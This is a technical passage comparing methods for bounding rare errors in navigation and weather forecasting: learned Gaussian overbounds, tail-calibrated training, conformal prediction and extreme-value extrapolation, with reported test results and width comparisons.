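A classical overbound uses the same Gaussian in all conditions, so it must be wide enough for the worst ones. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output an overbound for the current conditions, such as a satellite's elevation and signal strength. Because the errors may be biased or skewed, the network predicts separate Gaussians for the lower and upper tails. Training estimates 100 quantiles of the error distribution and pushes each Gaussian outside them, with a penalty for unnecessary width. Liu and colleagues train five such networks and use the most conservative bound for each tail.

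They tested the method on three kinds of navigation error and compared the width of the protection interval for a single error with that of a fixed Gaussian overbound:

- For tropospheric errors at a Hong Kong station, a version for symmetric errors was 6% narrower.
- For multipath errors recorded by a car among tall buildings, the learned interval was 83% narrower on average.
- For ionospheric errors from 19 Hong Kong stations during severe disturbances, with more than three million samples, it was 91% narrower. It was also 70% narrower than a standard method that already adapts to conditions.

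The large gains came from letting the bound vary with the conditions. A simpler method, which fits a zero-mean Gaussian to one predicted quantile, failed the overbounding condition on at least one side in every test that included it.

On a synthetic distribution with three peaks, where the exact limits are known, the learned interval was 20% wider than necessary for one error and 42% wider for the average of ten. Liu and colleagues left conformal prediction out of their comparisons because splitting the miss rate among the errors gives much wider limits. For the average of ten Gaussian errors at a one-sided risk of 1 in 1,000, splitting gives a limit of 3.7 standard deviations of a single error, while adding the overbounds gives a limit of 0.98.

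The guarantee covers a much smaller part of the tail than aviation requires. Liu and colleagues enforce the condition at the 100 quantiles and prove that it also holds between them, from some level $\tau_{\min}$ above zero to the median. The proof assumes that the error distribution is continuous and strictly increasing there, that the grid of quantiles has a known spacing, and that the real and Gaussian quantiles change at a limited rate. The bound's margin over the real quantile at every grid point must also exceed the spacing multiplied by the sum of these two rates.

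This margin grows quickly towards the tail. With quantiles 1% apart, the Gaussian's rate of change alone requires a margin of about 0.4 standard deviations for $\tau_{\min}$ = 1%, 3 for 0.1% and 19,000 for 1 in 10 million. The protection levels in the tests use a risk of 0.1%, so even at that level a tight bound is unlikely to meet the requirement. The evidence for rarer errors consists of plots and counts on the available data, which are subject to the rule of three.

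### Training for tail calibration

Training can also target the tail, though this does not provide a bound. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the usual loss for miscalibrated forecasts of how often outcomes exceed a threshold and by how much. It also tests a score that gives extra weight to accuracy above the threshold.

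They tested both on three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. The threshold was 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of wind speeds exceed. The table shows the improvement over ordinary training, where negative values mean worse performance.

| Model | Added term | Average score | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
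| Linear | Weighted score | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and the gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms. The weighted score seems the better choice here, since it improved the tail by almost half in every model and hardly reduced average accuracy.

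Wessel and colleagues also trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The average score and overall calibration hardly varied, but some networks were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to test its tail calibration again, even if its average score has not changed. Both added terms reduced the variation in tail calibration.

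These results concern strong winds rather than large forecast errors. One outcome in 40 exceeds the threshold, which is a far higher rate than those used in aviation. Wessel and colleagues say they lacked the data to use higher thresholds.

### Assumptions, data and width

| Method | Main assumptions | Data required | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | New cases exchangeable with calibration cases | At least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases for a miss rate of $\alpha$ | Follows the observed errors, but varies widely when the largest score sets it |
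| Conformal prediction by group | The same within each group | The same number in each group | Adapts to the chosen groups |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Also a generalized Pareto tail | Enough large scores to fit the tail | Very sensitive to the fitted shape |
| Gaussian overbound | A Gaussian covers the real tail; for sums, also independent, symmetric, single-peaked errors | Enough to justify the tail, with no fixed number | Wide for one error, much narrower than split intervals for a sum |
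| Learned overbound | Also smooth quantiles and a sufficient margin | Enough to learn 100 quantiles in all conditions | 6% to 91% narrower than a fixed overbound in tests |
| Training for tail calibration | No guarantee | Enough outcomes above the threshold | Sets no limit by itself |

The haze example allows a direct comparison of widths. The last column is for the average of ten independent errors of this kind.

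| Limit | One error, 1 miss in 1,000 | One error, 1 in a million | Average of ten, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest valid limit | 8.2 m | 19 m | 1.5 m |
| Conformal, 999 cases | 5 to 14 m in 90% of calibrations | infinite | infinite, if the miss rate is split |
| Gaussian overbound | 16 m | 24 m | 5.2 m |

For a single error with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the overbound is twice as wide as necessary. Conformal prediction usually gives a narrower limit, but that limit is sometimes too narrow. At a miss rate of 1 in a million, the overbound is only about 25% wider than necessary, and conformal prediction gives no finite limit. To bound the average, an engineer could apply conformal prediction to 999 measured averages instead of splitting the miss rate, but would then need new data for every other combination of errors.

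The overbound's advantage depends on knowing that errors in haze are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 m. A calibration set of 999 images contains only about ten with haze, too few to establish either fact. If haze occasionally caused errors of 100 m, the 24 m limit would be wrong, and those ten images would probably not reveal it.
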